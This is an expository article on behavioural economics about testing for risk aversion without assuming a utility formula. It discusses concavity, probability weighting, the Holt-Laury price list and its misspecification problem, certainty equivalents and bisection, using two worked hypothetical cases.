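# Testing risk aversion without a fitted utility function

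## Risk aversion, concave utility and probability weighting

Risk aversion is the tendency to prefer a sure amount of money to a gamble that pays the same amount on average. It helps explain why people buy insurance, how much they save, how they split their investments between shares and safer assets, and how they bid in some auctions. Economists usually model it with a utility function, a rule that gives each amount of money a value. In that model a risk-averse person's utility function is concave, which means each extra dollar adds no more value than the one before. To measure risk aversion, economists usually choose a formula for the function and estimate its parameters from people's choices. Some researchers have instead built tests that need no formula. The theory behind those tests is mostly about how the shape of the utility function, which can't be observed directly, relates to the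 choices researchers observe.

### Lotteries and expected utility

A lottery is a list of money prizes with their probabilities. A coin flip that pays $38.50 on heads and $1 on tails is a lottery with two prizes, each with probability 0.5. Its expected value is the average of the prizes weighted by their probabilities, here 0.5 × $38.50 + 0.5 × $1 = $19.75. A risk-neutral person cares only about expected value, and so would find the coin flip as good as $19.75 in cash.

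Expected utility is the model in which people average the utilities of the prizes and not the prizes themselves. If a lottery pays amounts x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its value to the person is

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

where u is the utility function (often "Bernoulli utility"). The probabilities go into the sum just as they are. Whatever attitude the person has to risk must therefore come from the shape of u. The scale of u is arbitrary, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, changes no choice. Researchers can thus set the utility of the smallest prize at 0 and that of the largest at 1 without losing anything.

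### Concavity with three amounts

Take any three amounts x < y < z. Utility is concave if, for every such triple, the slope from x to y is at least as great as the slope from y to z:

(u(y) − u(x)) / (y − x) ≥ (u(z) − u(y)) / (z − y)

Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the amount. The utilities of $0, $25 and $100 are 0, 5 and 10. Between $0 and $25 the curve rises by 5 over $25, a slope of 0.2. Between $25 and $100 it rises by 5 over $75, a slope of about 0.07.

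The same inequality also describes a choice. Multiply both sides by the two (positive) denominators, collect the terms in u(y) and divide by z − x. The result is

u(y) ≥ λu(x) + (1 − λ)u(z), with λ = (z − y) / (z − x)

A lottery that pays x with probability λ and z with probability 1 − λ, where x < y < z and λ = (z − y)/(z − x), has an expected value of y. An expected-utility maximiser likes y for sure at least as much as this lottery exactly when the slope of the utility function from x to y is at least the slope from y to z. For example, a person with square-root utility prefers $25 for sure (utility 5) to a lottery that pays nothing with probability λ = 0.75 and $100 otherwise (expected utility 2.5).

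People have long disagreed about what u measures. Alaoui and Penta (2025) recount the dispute in *What's in a u?*. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli took the curve to flatten because a second billion dollars adds less satisfaction than the first. In the 1950s, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage took u to represent only a person's attitude to risk. Alaoui and Penta split u into two parts, one for how much a person values extra money when nothing is uncertain and one for how much they dislike risk itself, so two people could have the same u for different reasons. A test of concavity does not need to settle this, since it concerns only the shape of u, not its cause.

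### Two definitions of risk aversion

Economists also define risk aversion by behaviour, without a utility function. *Risk attitudes in axiomatic decision theory* (Baccelli, 2017) sets out the standard definitions. A person is weakly risk averse if, for every lottery, they like its expected value in cash at least as much as the lottery itself. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good as the lottery, and the risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent. Weak risk aversion therefore means that the risk premium is never negative.

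Strong risk aversion covers comparisons in which both options are risky. A mean-preserving spread of a lottery is made by moving probability from one prize to a lower and a higher one, in proportions that leave the mean unchanged. In Baccelli's example, a lottery pays 15 or 5 with equal chances. Moving half of the probability on 15 up to 25 and the other half down to 5 gives a new lottery that pays 25 with probability 0.25 and 5 with probability 0.75. Both lotteries average 10. A person is strongly risk averse if they never prefer a mean-preserving spread to the original lottery.

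Strong risk aversion implies weak risk aversion, because every lottery is a spread (or the result of several spreads) of its own expected value. The converse fails in general, since a person may always prefer a lottery's expected value to the lottery itself and yet sometimes choose the riskier of two risky options. Under expected utility, both definitions are equivalent to concave utility, because weak risk aversion implies concave utility, which in turn implies strong risk aversion.

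Start from concavity. A single spread takes some probability q off a middle prize m and moves it to a lower prize l and a higher prize h, a share λ going down and 1 − λ going up, with λ chosen so that the mean stays put. The change in expected utility is

q × [λu(l) + (1 − λ)u(h) − u(m)]

When u is concave, the three-amount inequality implies that the bracket cannot be positive. The person therefore never gains from a spread, which is strong risk aversion. The rest of the lottery cancels out, and q affects only the size of the loss, not its sign. Both results depend on expected utility being linear in probabilities.

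Strong risk aversion implies weak risk aversion, as shown above. It remains to show that weak risk aversion makes u concave. Suppose a person is weakly risk averse, and take any x < y < z. The person likes getting y for sure at least as much as the lottery between x and z that averages y. Under expected utility, that preference is the three-amount inequality. Since the inequality holds for every x < y < z, u is concave.

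Concavity implies weak risk aversion directly through Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a concave function is never more than the function of the average. A concave curve always has a straight line that touches it at the lottery's mean and lies on or above it everywhere else. Because the line is straight, its average height over the prizes equals its height at the mean, where it meets the curve. The curve never rises above the line, so its average height over the prizes can be no greater. With square-root utility, the expected utilities in Baccelli's example are 3.16 for 10 in cash, 3.05 for the even chance of 15 or 5, and 2.93 for the spread.

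In the classic treatment, *Increasing Risk* (1970), Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz asked when one lottery is riskier than another with the same mean. They compared four definitions: the riskier lottery is the other one plus random noise that averages zero; every person with concave utility prefers the other one; the riskier lottery has more weight in its tails; the riskier lottery has the greater variance. They showed that the definitions based on noise, preference and tails rank lotteries the same way, and that variance gives a different ranking. To prove that concave utility implies a dislike of added noise, they applied Jensen's inequality to each prize in turn and then averaged over the prizes.

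Part of Rothschild and Stiglitz's proof contained an error that bears on how to define a spread. They had defined a single spread as a shift of probability among four prizes. In *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*, Abe (2024) recounts that two groups of economists found the flaw in the 1990s and thought they could fix it. Deb and Seo then showed in 2011 that four-prize spreads cannot always turn one lottery into a riskier one, but that three-prize spreads (one prize loses probability, a lower and a higher one gain it) always can. Abe's proof constructs the series of three-prize spreads directly. At each step it takes the three smallest prizes that need, in ascending order, more, less and more probability, and moves probability from the middle one to the other two. The theorem therefore holds with the three-prize definition, and a person who dislikes every such spread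 dislikes every increase in risk in Rothschild and Stiglitz's sense.

### Measuring how concave the curve is

Concavity is a yes-or-no property. For the degree of risk aversion economists use the Arrow-Pratt index, named after Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt, who proposed it in the mid-1960s:

A(x) = −u″(x) / u′(x)

Here u′ is the slope of utility at the amount x and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. The minus sign makes the index positive for a concave curve. Dividing by u′ removes the arbitrary scale of u. If every utility doubles, u″ and u′ both double and the index stays the same.

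The index measures how much a person would pay to avoid a small risk. Suppose that someone with wealth x faces a small gamble with mean zero and variance σ². Paying a premium π to be rid of it lowers utility by about π × u′(x). Bearing it changes expected utility by about ½σ² × u″(x), which is a loss when utility is concave. Setting the two losses equal gives

π ≈ ½σ² × A(x)

A coin flip to win or lose $10 has a variance of 100. A person whose index is 0.002 would pay about ten cents to avoid it, and a person whose index is 0.02 would pay about a dollar.

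The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published this index in 1952, before Arrow and Pratt. Kadane and Bellone (2009), in *De Finetti on Risk Aversion*, quote the finance scholar Mark Rubinstein, who credited de Finetti with the notion of absolute risk aversion, its link to the premium for small bets, and the special case in which the index is constant. They examine how far de Finetti deserves this credit and correct some minor errors in his work. Some economists now name the index after all three men, as Montesano (2010) does in *Risk Aversion* with "de Finetti-Arrow-Pratt index".

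Baillon and L'Haridon (2020), in *Discrete Arrow–Pratt indexes for risk and uncertainty*, point out that experimenters cannot observe the Arrow–Pratt index directly from choices, because it is calculated from utility and people's choices reveal only their preferences between options. The index also depends on second derivatives, which describe infinitesimal changes, whereas an experimenter can offer only whole dollars or cents.

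The usual way round this is to assume a formula. Two are standard. Constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, uses the exponential function

u(x) = 1 − e^(−αx)

for which A(x) equals α at every amount. A person with this utility would pay the same premium to avoid a given gamble whether poor or rich. Constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA, uses the power function

u(x) = x^(1−ρ) / (1 − ρ)

with the natural logarithm in its place when ρ is 1. Here A(x) equals ρ/x, so the relative index x × A(x) equals ρ at every amount. If such a person's wealth and the gamble both double, the premium doubles too. Once the experimenter has estimated α or ρ from a set of choices, the index follows for every amount of money, including amounts that nobody asked about.

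A method of this kind is parametric, which is convenient but restricts the results in advance. As Baillon and L'Haridon note, fitting an exponential function forces the index to be insensitive to wealth, whatever the person's preferences. CRRA likewise forces the index to fall in inverse proportion to the amount. A more basic restriction is that each formula gives a curve that bends the same way over its whole range. If a person's utility flattens and then steepens again, neither family can represent it, and the fitting procedure will assign that person the nearest curve in whichever family is being fitted.

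A non-parametric method assumes no formula for utility. It either finds utilities at particular amounts or tests inequalities that must hold if utility is concave. A finding that utility is or is not concave therefore comes from the person's choices rather than from a formula the experimenter chose. However, the result covers only the amounts used in the questions, so it does not by itself predict choices at other stakes. The method also seldom yields a single number for each person that researchers can compare across studies, and a careless answer that a fitted curve would have smoothed over may determine the result. "Non-parametric" refers only to utility here, so such a method may still make the substantial assumption that people follow expected utility.

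### When people weight probabilities

People depart from expected utility in systematic ways. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave two problems to 156 money managers at a workshop, with payoffs that depended on the difference between that day's and the next day's close of the Dow Jones index. In the first problem, the managers chose between a certain $25,000 and an option that paid $25,000 if the difference was under 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was more than 35. The certain $25,000 was chosen by 68% of them. The second problem was the same except that both options paid nothing if the difference was under 30 points. Under expected utility, that case contributes the same amount to both options in each problem, so the change should not lead anyone to switch. Yet 77% now preferred the chance of $75,000, and 53% of the managers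 chose the certain $25,000 in the first problem and the chance of $75,000 in the second.

One explanation is probability weighting, in which people value a lottery as if its probabilities were larger or smaller than they are. The money managers minded losing the same amount of probability more when an outcome had been certain than when its chance had been modest. The economist Maurice Allais had found the same pattern in the 1950s, when a move from 99% to 100% mattered more to people than a move from 10% to 11%.

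Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin introduced in 1982, adds this feature to expected utility. For a lottery that pays x with probability p and a smaller amount y otherwise, its value is

w(p)u(x) + (1 − w(p))u(y)

where the weighting function w turns a probability into a weight between 0 and 1, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. If w(p) = p for every p, the formula is expected utility again. With more than two prizes the weights depend on rank, hence the name. The weight of a prize is w of the chance of getting that prize or better, minus w of the chance of getting something strictly better. For gains, the model coincides with the 1992 version of prospect theory, the theory of choice that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed.

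With probability weighting, risk aversion no longer depends only on the shape of u. Suppose utility is linear, u(x) = x. The person then values the lottery at y + w(p)(x − y), while its expected value is y + p(x − y). Whenever w(p) is smaller than p, the person values the lottery below its expected value and would rather have the expected value in cash. This risk aversion comes entirely from the weighting, since each extra dollar adds the same utility. The economist Menahem Yaari, who developed this linear case in 1987, objected that expected utility ties attitudes to risk to attitudes to wealth, although they are, in the phrase that Alaoui and Penta quote, "horses of different colors".

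The weighting that people show does not always point towards caution. Tversky and Kahneman asked 25 graduate students to choose between lotteries and a range of sure amounts. Where the chance of the larger gain was at least 50%, 88% of the choices were risk averse. Where it was 10% or less, 78% were risk seeking. The median student found a 10% chance of $50 as good as $9 in cash, nearly twice its expected value of $5. No concave utility function can produce that answer under expected utility, since concavity never makes a lottery worth more than its mean. To summarise the data Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formula

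w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and the median estimate of γ for gains was 0.61. With that value w lies above p for small probabilities and below p for moderate and large ones. The utility they estimated alongside it was a power function with a median exponent of 0.88, which is only slightly curved. Their experiment, in other words, traced most of the risk aversion over gains to the weighting.

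### Ann and Bob

Two hypothetical people show how far choices can differ from what the curvature of a utility function suggests. Ann follows expected utility exactly, but her utility function is not concave. The amounts she can win are the four prizes from an experiment in *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023), and her utility is linear between one prize and the next.

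| Amount | Ann's utility | Slope from the amount before |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0 | – |
| $16 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| $21 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| $38.50 | 1 | 0.02 |

Ann's utility curve is not concave, because its last slope is twice the one before it. It is not convex either, because its slope falls earlier on. Goeree and García-Pola describe how a person might come to have such preferences: $16 and $21 are similar prizes and may feel much the same, while $1 and $38.50 stand apart from them. Ann is therefore cautious about some gambles and eager for others. For example, an even chance of $16 or $38.50 gives her an expected utility of 0.80. The gamble's expected value, $27.25, has a utility of only 0.775 to her, so she prefers the gamble to a sure $27.25.

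Bob's utility is a straight line, so every dollar is worth the same to him. A straight line counts as concave because its slope never rises, but it adds no risk aversion of its own. Bob weights probabilities by Tversky and Kahneman's formula with γ = 0.61, which turns a probability of 0.5 into a weight of about 0.42 and a probability of 0.1 into a weight of about 0.19. A gamble with a 10% chance of $38.50, and $1 otherwise, has an expected value of $4.75, but Bob values it at about $8.

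A coin flip between $1 and $38.50 has an expected value of $19.75. Ann's expected utility from the flip is 0.50, the same as she would get from $13.50 in cash. Bob values the flip at about $16.80. Both would take $19.75 in cash over the flip, and from that choice alone an observer could not tell either of them from a person who has a strictly concave utility function and weights outcomes by their actual probabilities.

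## How a fitted curve can report risk aversion that is not there

A single choice, such as the one between the coin flip and $19.75, gives little information about a person, so experimenters usually ask for a series of choices in a price list, a table with two options in each row and a probability or prize that changes from row to row. The experimenter looks for the row at which a person switches from one option to the other. The best-known list comes from *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002), and economists have since used lists of this type in hundreds of experiments.

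### From a switching point to a parameter

Each row of the Holt-Laury list offers a choice between a "safe" lottery and a "risky" one. Both pay their larger prize with the same probability, which rises from 0.1 in the first row to 1 in the last. In the version that Goeree and García-Pola gave to 72 people, the safe lottery pays $21 or $16 and the risky lottery pays $38.50 or $1. At the end, the experimenter draws one row at random and plays out the lottery the person chose in that row.

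| Row | Probability of the larger prize | Expected value, safe | Expected value, risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | $16.50 | $4.75 |
| 2 | 0.2 | $17.00 | $8.50 |
| 3 | 0.3 | $17.50 | $12.25 |
| 4 | 0.4 | $18.00 | $16.00 |
| 5 | 0.5 | $18.50 | $19.75 |
| 6 | 0.6 | $19.00 | $23.50 |
| 7 | 0.7 | $19.50 | $27.25 |
| 8 | 0.8 | $20.00 | $31.00 |
| 9 | 0.9 | $20.50 | $34.75 |
| 10 | 1.0 | $21.00 | $38.50 |

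A risk-neutral person takes the safe lottery in the first four rows and the risky one from the fifth row on. More than four safe choices therefore look like risk aversion, and fewer than four look like a taste for risk.

To turn the switching point into a number, the experimenter assumes CRRA utility and works out which values of the parameter ρ fit the choices. In row 6 a person with ρ = 0.37 finds the two lotteries equally good, and anyone with a higher ρ prefers the safe one. In row 7 the two are equally good at ρ = 0.64. So if the formula is right, a person who takes the safe lottery in row 6 and the risky one in row 7 has a ρ between 0.37 and 0.64. Square-root utility (ρ = 0.5) fits these choices, since it gives the safe lottery the higher expected utility in row 6 (4.35 against 4.12) and the lower one in row 7 (4.41 against 4.64).

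Holt and Laury used smaller prizes in their basic version, $2.00 or $1.60 for the safe option and $3.85 or $0.10 for the risky one, which gives slightly different ranges. They labeled each number of safe choices, from "highly risk loving" for none or one to "stay in bed" for nine or ten. About two thirds of their subjects made more than four safe choices even at these low stakes.

### The triangle of possible utilities

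Goeree and García-Pola used geometry to show how much of this result comes from the formula. Only four amounts appear in the list, so only four utilities matter. We can set the utility of $1 to 0 and that of $38.50 to 1, and call the utilities of $16 and $21 u₁ and u₂. Anyone who follows expected utility and never prefers less money to more has 0 ≤ u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ 1. On a graph with u₁ on the horizontal axis and u₂ on the vertical axis, the possible pairs fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

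For these four amounts, the condition for concavity is:

u₁/15 ≥ (u₂ − u₁)/5 ≥ (1 − u₂)/17.5

The first inequality simplifies to u₁ ≥ ¾u₂ and the second to u₂ ≥ (7/9)u₁ + 2/9. Each gives a straight line across the triangle. The two lines cross at (0.40, 0.53), the point for linear utility, and divide the triangle into four regions.

| Region | u₁ ≥ ¾u₂ | u₂ ≥ (7/9)u₁ + 2/9 | Share of the triangle's area |
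|---|---|---|---|
| Concave | yes | yes | 12% |
| Convex | no | no | 9% |
| Flattest between $16 and $21 | yes | no | 13% |
| Steepest between $16 and $21 | no | yes | 66% |

The areas show how restrictive concavity is, but they don't predict how many people have each kind of utility. Ann's point, (0.60, 0.65), satisfies the first inequality but not the second, which requires a u₂ of at least 0.69 here. Her point is therefore in the region for utilities that are flattest between $16 and $21.

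Now consider what a choice in the list reveals. A person takes the safe lottery at probability p when pu₂ + (1 − p)u₁ is at least p, which is the same as

u₁ / (1 − u₂) ≥ p / (1 − p)

The left-hand side is the utility gained between $1 and $16 divided by the utility gained between $21 and $38.50. The switching row bounds only this ratio. Drichoutis and Lusk (2012), in *What can multiple price lists really tell us about risk preferences?*, also point out that the list can identify at most these two utility differences. Concavity requires the slope between $16 and $21 to lie between the other two slopes, but the list does not measure the utility gained over that middle step.

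In the triangle, each number of safe choices corresponds to a thin smaller triangle with its tip at the corner (0, 1) and its base on the diagonal edge where u₁ = u₂. For six safe choices, the base runs from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.7). Near the tip, almost all the utility comes from moving from $16 to $21, so the utility curve is steepest in the middle. Near the base, $16 and $21 have nearly the same utility, so the curve is flattest in the middle. All ten smaller triangles contain curves of both shapes, so a person whose utility is neither concave nor convex can make any number of safe choices.

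The CRRA formula allows only one pair (u₁, u₂) for each value of ρ, and these pairs form a single curve through the large triangle. Fitting the formula replaces all the points in a smaller triangle with the short piece of the curve that crosses it. For six safe choices, that piece runs from ρ = 0.37 to ρ = 0.64, and every utility function on it is concave. Statisticians call this error misspecification, meaning that the assumed formula cannot represent what it is supposed to describe.

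Ann's ratio is 0.60/0.35, or about 1.71, so she switches at a probability of about 0.63. She makes six safe choices and gets a ρ of 0.37 to 0.64. A person with square-root utility, for whom u₁ and u₂ are 0.58 and 0.69, gets the same result. So does someone with utilities of 0.20 and 0.90, whose utility rises far more per dollar between $16 and $21 than anywhere else. Of the three, only the person with square-root utility is risk averse in the economist's sense. Any CRRA curve in Ann's range also wrongly predicts that she would take $27.25 in cash over an even chance of $16 or $38.50.

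Changing the formula does not help much. Goeree and García-Pola note that using CARA would only put a different curve through the same triangles, and they say the same of the more flexible formula that Holt and Laury eventually adopted. Their conclusion that the list is unfit to measure risk aversion of any kind is a little too strong, because under expected utility three or fewer safe choices rule out concavity. A concave function makes the ratio at least 15/17.5, or 0.86, and anyone with such a ratio makes at least four safe choices. Five or more safe choices show that the average slope of utility is steeper between $1 and $16 than between $21 and $38.50. Concavity implies this, but Ann's utility also satisfies it.

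### Probability weighting in the same list

Bob's utility is linear, so his ratio is exactly 0.86, but he compares it with w(p)/(1 − w(p)) instead of p/(1 − p). He takes the safe lottery as long as his weight on the larger prize is below about 0.46. That weight is 0.42 when the probability is 0.5 and 0.47 when it is 0.6, so he makes five safe choices, one more than a risk-neutral person, and the CRRA formula gives him a ρ between 0.11 and 0.37. Ann's false reading comes from the assumed shape of utility, but Bob's comes from the assumption of expected utility, so a more flexible utility function would not remove it.

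Drichoutis and Lusk make the same point with a person much like Bob, and they also looked for his pattern in data. They gave several lists to 100 students at the University of Ioannina in Greece and dropped 16 who did not take the larger sum in the last row, where both sums were certain. They then fitted a model with both CRRA utility and probability weighting to the answers on the Holt-Laury list. The average student looked risk averse on that list, but the estimate of ρ was 0.004, not statistically different from zero, so the fitted utility curve was nearly straight. The weighting parameter was 0.50, well below the value of 1 that means no weighting. When they multiplied the prizes by five, ρ was still not statistically different from zero.

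That estimate does not depend on CRRA, because a version fitted with the two utility differences left free matched the data exactly as well. But if CRRA and a formula-free utility always fit this list equally well, nobody can use the list to check whether CRRA is right.

### What 72 people did

In Goeree and García-Pola's sample, 69.4% of people made five or more safe choices, much as in earlier studies. The same people also chose between lotteries and their mean-preserving spreads, which tests directly whether utility is concave. Those with five or more safe choices gave answers consistent with concavity 29.7% of the time, compared with 29.6% for the whole sample. The number of safe choices was not significantly related to the rate of answers consistent with concavity (p = 0.64).

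Goeree and García-Pola conclude that misspecification raises the apparent share of risk aversion from 30% to almost 70%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 30% is a share of answers and the 70% is a share of people. Misspecification also may not explain the whole gap, because people like Bob also make five or more safe choices.

The completely flat relation is also surprising. Under expected utility, people with three or fewer safe choices cannot have a concave utility, so the two tasks should be at least somewhat related. The flat result suggests that answers were noisy or that many people were not following expected utility, though a weak relation would be easy to miss with 72 people. Everyone also did the price list first. Goeree and García-Pola registered a larger experiment in January 2025, with 350 to 400 people and both orders.

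### Other rows and other displays

Removing rows from a list can change people's choices in the rows that remain, so the number of safe choices does not measure a fixed feature of a person. In *Measuring risk aversion with lists*, Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2013) showed students in Barcelona either the full list of ten rows or only the first seven. With all ten rows, 71% chose the safe lottery in row 6 and 34% in row 7. With seven rows, the shares fell to 58% and 18%, although rows 6 and 7 were unchanged. With the prizes in the table above, going from six safe choices to five lowers a person's estimated ρ from 0.37–0.64 to 0.11–0.37.

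The effect was about as large when the list ran in reverse order, so the position of the rows did not cause it. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre could not say what did, and they found no significant effect of this kind in a list that compares a lottery with sure amounts. But their result is a problem for anyone who uses expected utility to interpret a list of lottery pairs, since in that model a choice between two lotteries does not depend on the other pairs on offer.

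Habib, Friedman and colleagues (2017) found in *Payoff and presentation modulation of elicited risk preferences in MPLs* that some changes to the prizes raised measured risk aversion and some graphical displays lowered it.

Part of what the list measures may be confusion. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, had students in Bari fill in a list of 10 or 20 rows, practise with dice for 24 unpaid rounds and then fill in the list again. The average number of safe choices did not change significantly. But students who made more mistakes recording their dice rolls and winnings made more safe choices the second time, even allowing for their initial choices. The samples were small, 42 people for the short list and 39 for the long one, and the difference between students with and without mistakes was clearest in the long list.

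Holden (2026), in *Decision Imprecision and the Measurement of Preferences in Multiple Price Lists*, reports from a large field experiment that people who choose less consistently tend to switch nearer the middle of a list. In the Holt-Laury list, a switch in the exact middle means five safe choices, which counts as slight risk aversion. However, Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre found no tendency to switch towards the middle in their seven-row lists.

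### The case for fitted curves

The advantage of a fitted curve is that it can predict choices at other stakes. Holt and Laury used theirs this way, and they also tested CRRA. If CRRA were right, multiplying every prize by the same number would leave the switching row unchanged. When they multiplied the prizes by 20 and paid in cash, the average number of safe choices rose from 5.2 to 6.0. Among 18 people who faced prizes 90 times as large, it rose from 5.3 to 7.2. Holt and Laury therefore rejected CRRA. CARA did no better, since a value of α that fitted the choices at low stakes predicted nine safe choices at 20 times the stakes.

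They then fitted the power-expo formula, which has two parameters and includes CRRA and CARA as special cases, and added a third parameter for random error. Under this formula, relative risk aversion rises with the amount while absolute risk aversion falls. With a single set of parameters, it came close to most of the average choices for prizes from a few dollars to several hundred.

In a comment on *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005) objected that the rise in risk aversion with stakes might partly reflect the order of the tasks. Holt and Laury answered the same year with a new experiment designed to avoid order effects. The objection from the triangle is separate. With the parameters Holt and Laury estimated, the power-expo curve is concave at every amount, so it could describe a group's average well and still be wrong about Ann.

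Researchers can also fit richer models if they collect richer data. Drichoutis and Lusk designed a second list that keeps every probability at 0.5 and varies the prizes, so it covers many more amounts than the four in the Holt-Laury list. They took the curvature of utility from this list and the probability weighting from the Holt-Laury list, then used both to predict choices in a third list. The combined model predicted about 83% of the choices correctly. The Holt-Laury estimates alone predicted equally well by that measure, but the combined model gave the choices a higher likelihood, especially at higher stakes.

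Predicting behaviour outside the laboratory is harder. Schneider and Sutter (2026) note in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior* that many studies link common measures of risk aversion to health, financial success or choice of occupation, but that many others find that these measures fail to predict what people do.

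## Certainty equivalents

In the Holt-Laury list both options are lotteries, so experimenters need a formula to turn the switching row into a measure of risk aversion. They don't need one if they compare a lottery with sure amounts of cash to find its certainty equivalent, the amount a subject considers as good as the lottery. The risk premium is the lottery's expected value minus this amount, and calculating it requires no utility function. Measuring the certainty equivalent accurately and working out what it implies about utility take more care.

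### Asking for the amount

The simplest procedure is matching. The experimenter describes a lottery and asks the person to name the sure amount that would be just as good. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, used matching with finance researchers in Mannheim and economics students in Maastricht. Participants imagined choosing between a risky investment and a safe one, and wrote down the safe return at which their preference would switch. Matching is quick, but people face no penalty for answering carelessly.

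*Measuring utility by a single-response sequential method* (Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, 1964) describes a mechanism, now known by its authors' names, in which a careless answer can leave a person worse off. The person owns the lottery and names the lowest price at which they would sell it. The experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the named price, the person sells and receives the offer. Otherwise they play the lottery. The named price decides whether a sale takes place but not what the seller receives, so the person does best by naming their true certainty equivalent. Ann values the coin flip between $1 and $38.50 at $13.50. If she asked for $15 and the offer was $14, she would keep a lottery worth less to her than the $14. If she asked for $12, she might have to sell for $12.50.

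Most recent experiments use a list of sure amounts. *Common Components of Risk and Uncertainty Attitudes Across Contexts and Domains* (Vieider, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2015) uses lists in which every row offers the same lottery against a different sure amount, rising from the lottery's lowest prize to its highest. People choose the lottery while the sure amount is small and switch as it grows. The certainty equivalent is estimated as the midpoint between the last amount they refused and the first they accepted. If the list rose in whole dollars, Ann would refuse $13 and accept $14, and the midpoint would be exactly her true value of $13.50. Bob would refuse $16 and accept $17, and the midpoint would be 27 cents below his true value of $16.77.

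The experimenter usually pays out one randomly chosen row. This rewards honest answers as long as people treat each row separately, as anyone who follows expected utility does. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra pointed out in 1987 that other people may see the whole procedure as one large lottery. Suppose Bob sells the coin flip through the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, with every offer between $1 and $38.50 equally likely. If he works out the probability of each final payment and weights those probabilities, his best asking price is about $16.30.

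That distortion is small, but lists do seem to change what people choose. Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland, in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, found that online workers picked a lottery over a sure payment significantly more often when the choice was part of a list, and they show that Karni and Safra's argument can account for this. Bouchouicha, Wu and Vieider (2023), in *Choice lists and standard patterns of risk-taking*, found the "fourfold pattern" of prospect theory when they used lists, but not when they showed people the same choices one at a time. In that pattern, people seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely and avoid it otherwise. The range of sure amounts matters too. Stewart, Chater and colleagues, in *Prospect Relativity*, found that the options on offer strongly influence people's certainty equivalents.

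### From an amount to an index

Two coin flips are enough to show how differently Ann and Bob behave.

| Even chance of | Expected value | Ann's certainty equivalent | Ann's premium | Bob's certainty equivalent | Bob's premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 or $38.50 | $19.75 | $13.50 | $6.25 | $16.77 | $2.98 |
| $16 or $38.50 | $27.25 | $28.50 | −$1.25 | $25.46 | $1.79 |

A premium in dollars depends on the size of the stakes. If we multiply both prizes of the first flip by ten, Bob's premium becomes $29.80, although his preferences are the same. Researchers therefore often divide the premium by the expected value, which gives 15% for Bob at either scale. But this relative premium changes if we add the same amount to both prizes. Adding $10 to both original prizes leaves Bob's premium at $2.98 but lowers his relative premium to 10%. Dividing by the gap between the two prizes would give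 0.08 in every case, because his premium is always the gap multiplied by the difference between the probability and his weight for it.

That last index suits Bob because his utility is a straight line. By contrast, a person with CARA utility and an Arrow-Pratt index of 0.002 has a premium of about ten cents on a coin flip between nothing and $20. A flip between nothing and $200 has a hundred times the variance and a premium of about $10, so both the relative premium and the premium divided by the gap rise tenfold. For this person, the premium should be divided by half the variance, an idea that Baillon and L'Haridon's discrete index makes exact. Which index stays constant therefore depends on the preferences being measured, so choosing an index brings back a little of what the fitted formula assumed.

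Only the sign of the premium is unaffected by this problem, since dividing by a positive number cannot change it. But even the sign can depend on the stakes. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, asked people what they would pay for lotteries and found that the size of the prize affected both the magnitude and the sign of the relative premium. For a given probability, willingness to pay followed a straight line when plotted against the prize on logarithmic scales. If such a line has a slope below 1, willingness to pay falls as a fraction of the expected value as the prize grows, so the same person can seek risk at small stakes and avoid it at large ones.

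### What a single answer proves

Under expected utility, if a person's certainty equivalent for a two-prize lottery is no higher than the lottery's mean, the three-amount inequality holds for the lower prize, the mean and the higher prize. Ann's answer of $13.50 shows that the inequality holds for $1, $19.75 and $38.50, but doesn't show that it holds for every triple. An observer who asked her nothing else would call her risk averse.

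Her answer of $28.50 to the second flip shows that the inequality fails for $16, $27.25 and $38.50. Concavity requires the inequality to hold for every triple, so under expected utility a single negative premium like hers disproves concave utility. A single positive premium can't prove it, because the inequality could still fail for another triple.

Bob's premiums are positive on both flips even though his utility is linear, so without expected utility, a positive premium does not establish that utility is concave. A negative premium is sometimes more informative. If a person gives the higher prize of a coin flip a weight of one half or less, as Bob does, weighting cannot raise the certainty equivalent above the mean, so an answer above the mean implies that utility is not concave. Ann's second answer would therefore count against concavity even if we allowed for that kind of weighting. This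 argument fails at small probabilities. The median student in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment valued a 10% chance of $50 at $9, but may well have had concave utility and overweighted the 10%.

### Bisection

With more questions, experimenters can recover points on the utility curve itself. Wakker and Deneffe describe the standard procedure, called bisection, which uses only even chances:

1. Set the utility of the lowest amount at 0 and of the highest at 1.
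2. Find the certainty equivalent of an even chance of the two. Under expected utility, its utility is 0.5.
3. Find the certainty equivalent of an even chance of the lowest amount and the amount from step 2. Its utility is 0.25.
4. Do the same with the amount from step 2 and the highest amount. This gives a utility of 0.75.

Each further round halves every interval in utility again. Successive points are equally far apart in utility, so the slope between two neighbours is steeper when they are closer together in dollars. Utility is concave over these points if the dollar steps never shrink as the amounts rise.

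| Utility under expected utility | Ann | Step | Bob | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 | – | $1 | – |
| 0.25 | $7.25 | $6.25 | $7.63 | $6.63 |
| 0.50 | $13.50 | $6.25 | $16.77 | $9.14 |
| 0.75 | $26.00 | $12.50 | $25.91 | $9.14 |
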